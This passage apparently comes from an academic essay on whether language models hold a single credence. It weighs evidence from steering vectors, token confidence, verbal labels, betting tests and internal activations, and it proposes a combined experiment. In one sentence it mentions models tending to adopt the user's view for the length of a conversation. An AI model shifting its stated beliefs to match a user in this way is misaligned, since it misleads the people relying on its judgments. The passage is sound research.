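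They argue that the vector worked mainly through confidence, because a statistical analysis attributed 67% of its effect to a shift of confidence from abstaining to the real answers and 26% to a change in the rule for using confidence. However, Gemma always chose its most probable option, so it abstained exactly when abstaining had the highest probability. Shifting probability away from abstaining is therefore almost the same as abstaining less, so it is unsurprising that the analysis linked them.

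Token confidence and verbal labels correlated at only about .3 to .4, yet each helped to predict abstention in all four models after the researchers controlled for the other. These findings complicate the idea of a single cause, but the added predictive value alone is compatible with one credence, because each reading can partly make up for the other's errors. In the same way, two faulty thermometers in a room would each help to predict whether someone opens the window, even though there is only one temperature.

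Gemma's internal activity just before it answered provides stronger evidence against a single cause. Kumaran and colleagues could predict 39% of the variance in the verbal labels and 58% of the variance in token confidence from this activity. It explained 27 percentage points of variance in the labels that token confidence could not, and 45 points of variance in token confidence that the labels could not. Much of what is unique to each reading is therefore already present inside the model and is not noise. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that both readings partly reflect a richer internal state with more than one dimension. One of those dimensions could be a credence, with the others acting as the reading-specific causes in the theory of error scores, but the data do not show which.

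### If no single credence fits

Suppose the neutral prompts in the running example keep giving .60, the leading prompts keep giving .80, and no measurement model with one credence and independent errors fits. The language model may have a different credence in each context. If so, its readings should agree within a context and move together between contexts. After the leading phrase, a percentage, a label and a bet should all indicate .80, the reading for not-A should be .20, and the answers to related questions should satisfy the law of total probability. If told to answer only when it is more than 70% confident, the language model should also abstain after the neutral prompt and answer after the leading one.

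This option has some support from the finding that models follow a claim more readily when its source has been accurate. But the option is still hard to distinguish from a tendency to adopt the user's view for the length of a conversation.

A second possibility is that the model's attitude is a range, from .60 to .80, with no exact value inside it. Philosophers use such ranges for people whose evidence is too limited to support a precise number. Bets could reveal such a range. If a ticket pays $1 when the claim is true, a model with a credence of .71 should buy it for 65 cents and sell it for 75, whereas a model with a range of .60 to .80 may decline to buy or sell at any price between 60 and 80 cents.

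Ordinary caution could produce the same refusals. To check for it, the researcher can offer tickets on a draw with an exact probability, such as a ticket that pays $1 if a ball drawn from a bag that is 70% red is red. If the model trades freely near 70 cents on the ball but refuses over a wide band of prices on the claim, a range is the better explanation. A model with a precise but noisy credence would instead buy on some runs and sell on others. If the model has a range, different prompts might draw out different values from it, and averaging those values would hide how wide the range is.

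The last possibility is that the model has no credence, only separate habits for producing percentages, labels and "yes" or "no". If so, the formats should agree poorly even within one context, and each should respond to factors that don't affect the others, such as the expected form of an answer. The low correlations between formats support this possibility, but they come from small or older models, and some of the formats were crude. The consistency of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 is evidence against it, although those models answered only one kind of request.

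A better experiment would combine steering with several formats. The researcher would build a vector from stated percentages alone, add it while the model considers a claim, and then ask for a label, a bet and a true-or-false answer about both the claim and its negation. If one credence lies behind the readings and the vector acts on it, all the readings for the claim should rise and those for its negation should fall by a matching amount. If only the percentages rise, the vector has changed only how the model states percentages. If many vectors, each built from a different format, changed only the readings in their own format, that would be good evidence that the formats share no credence.
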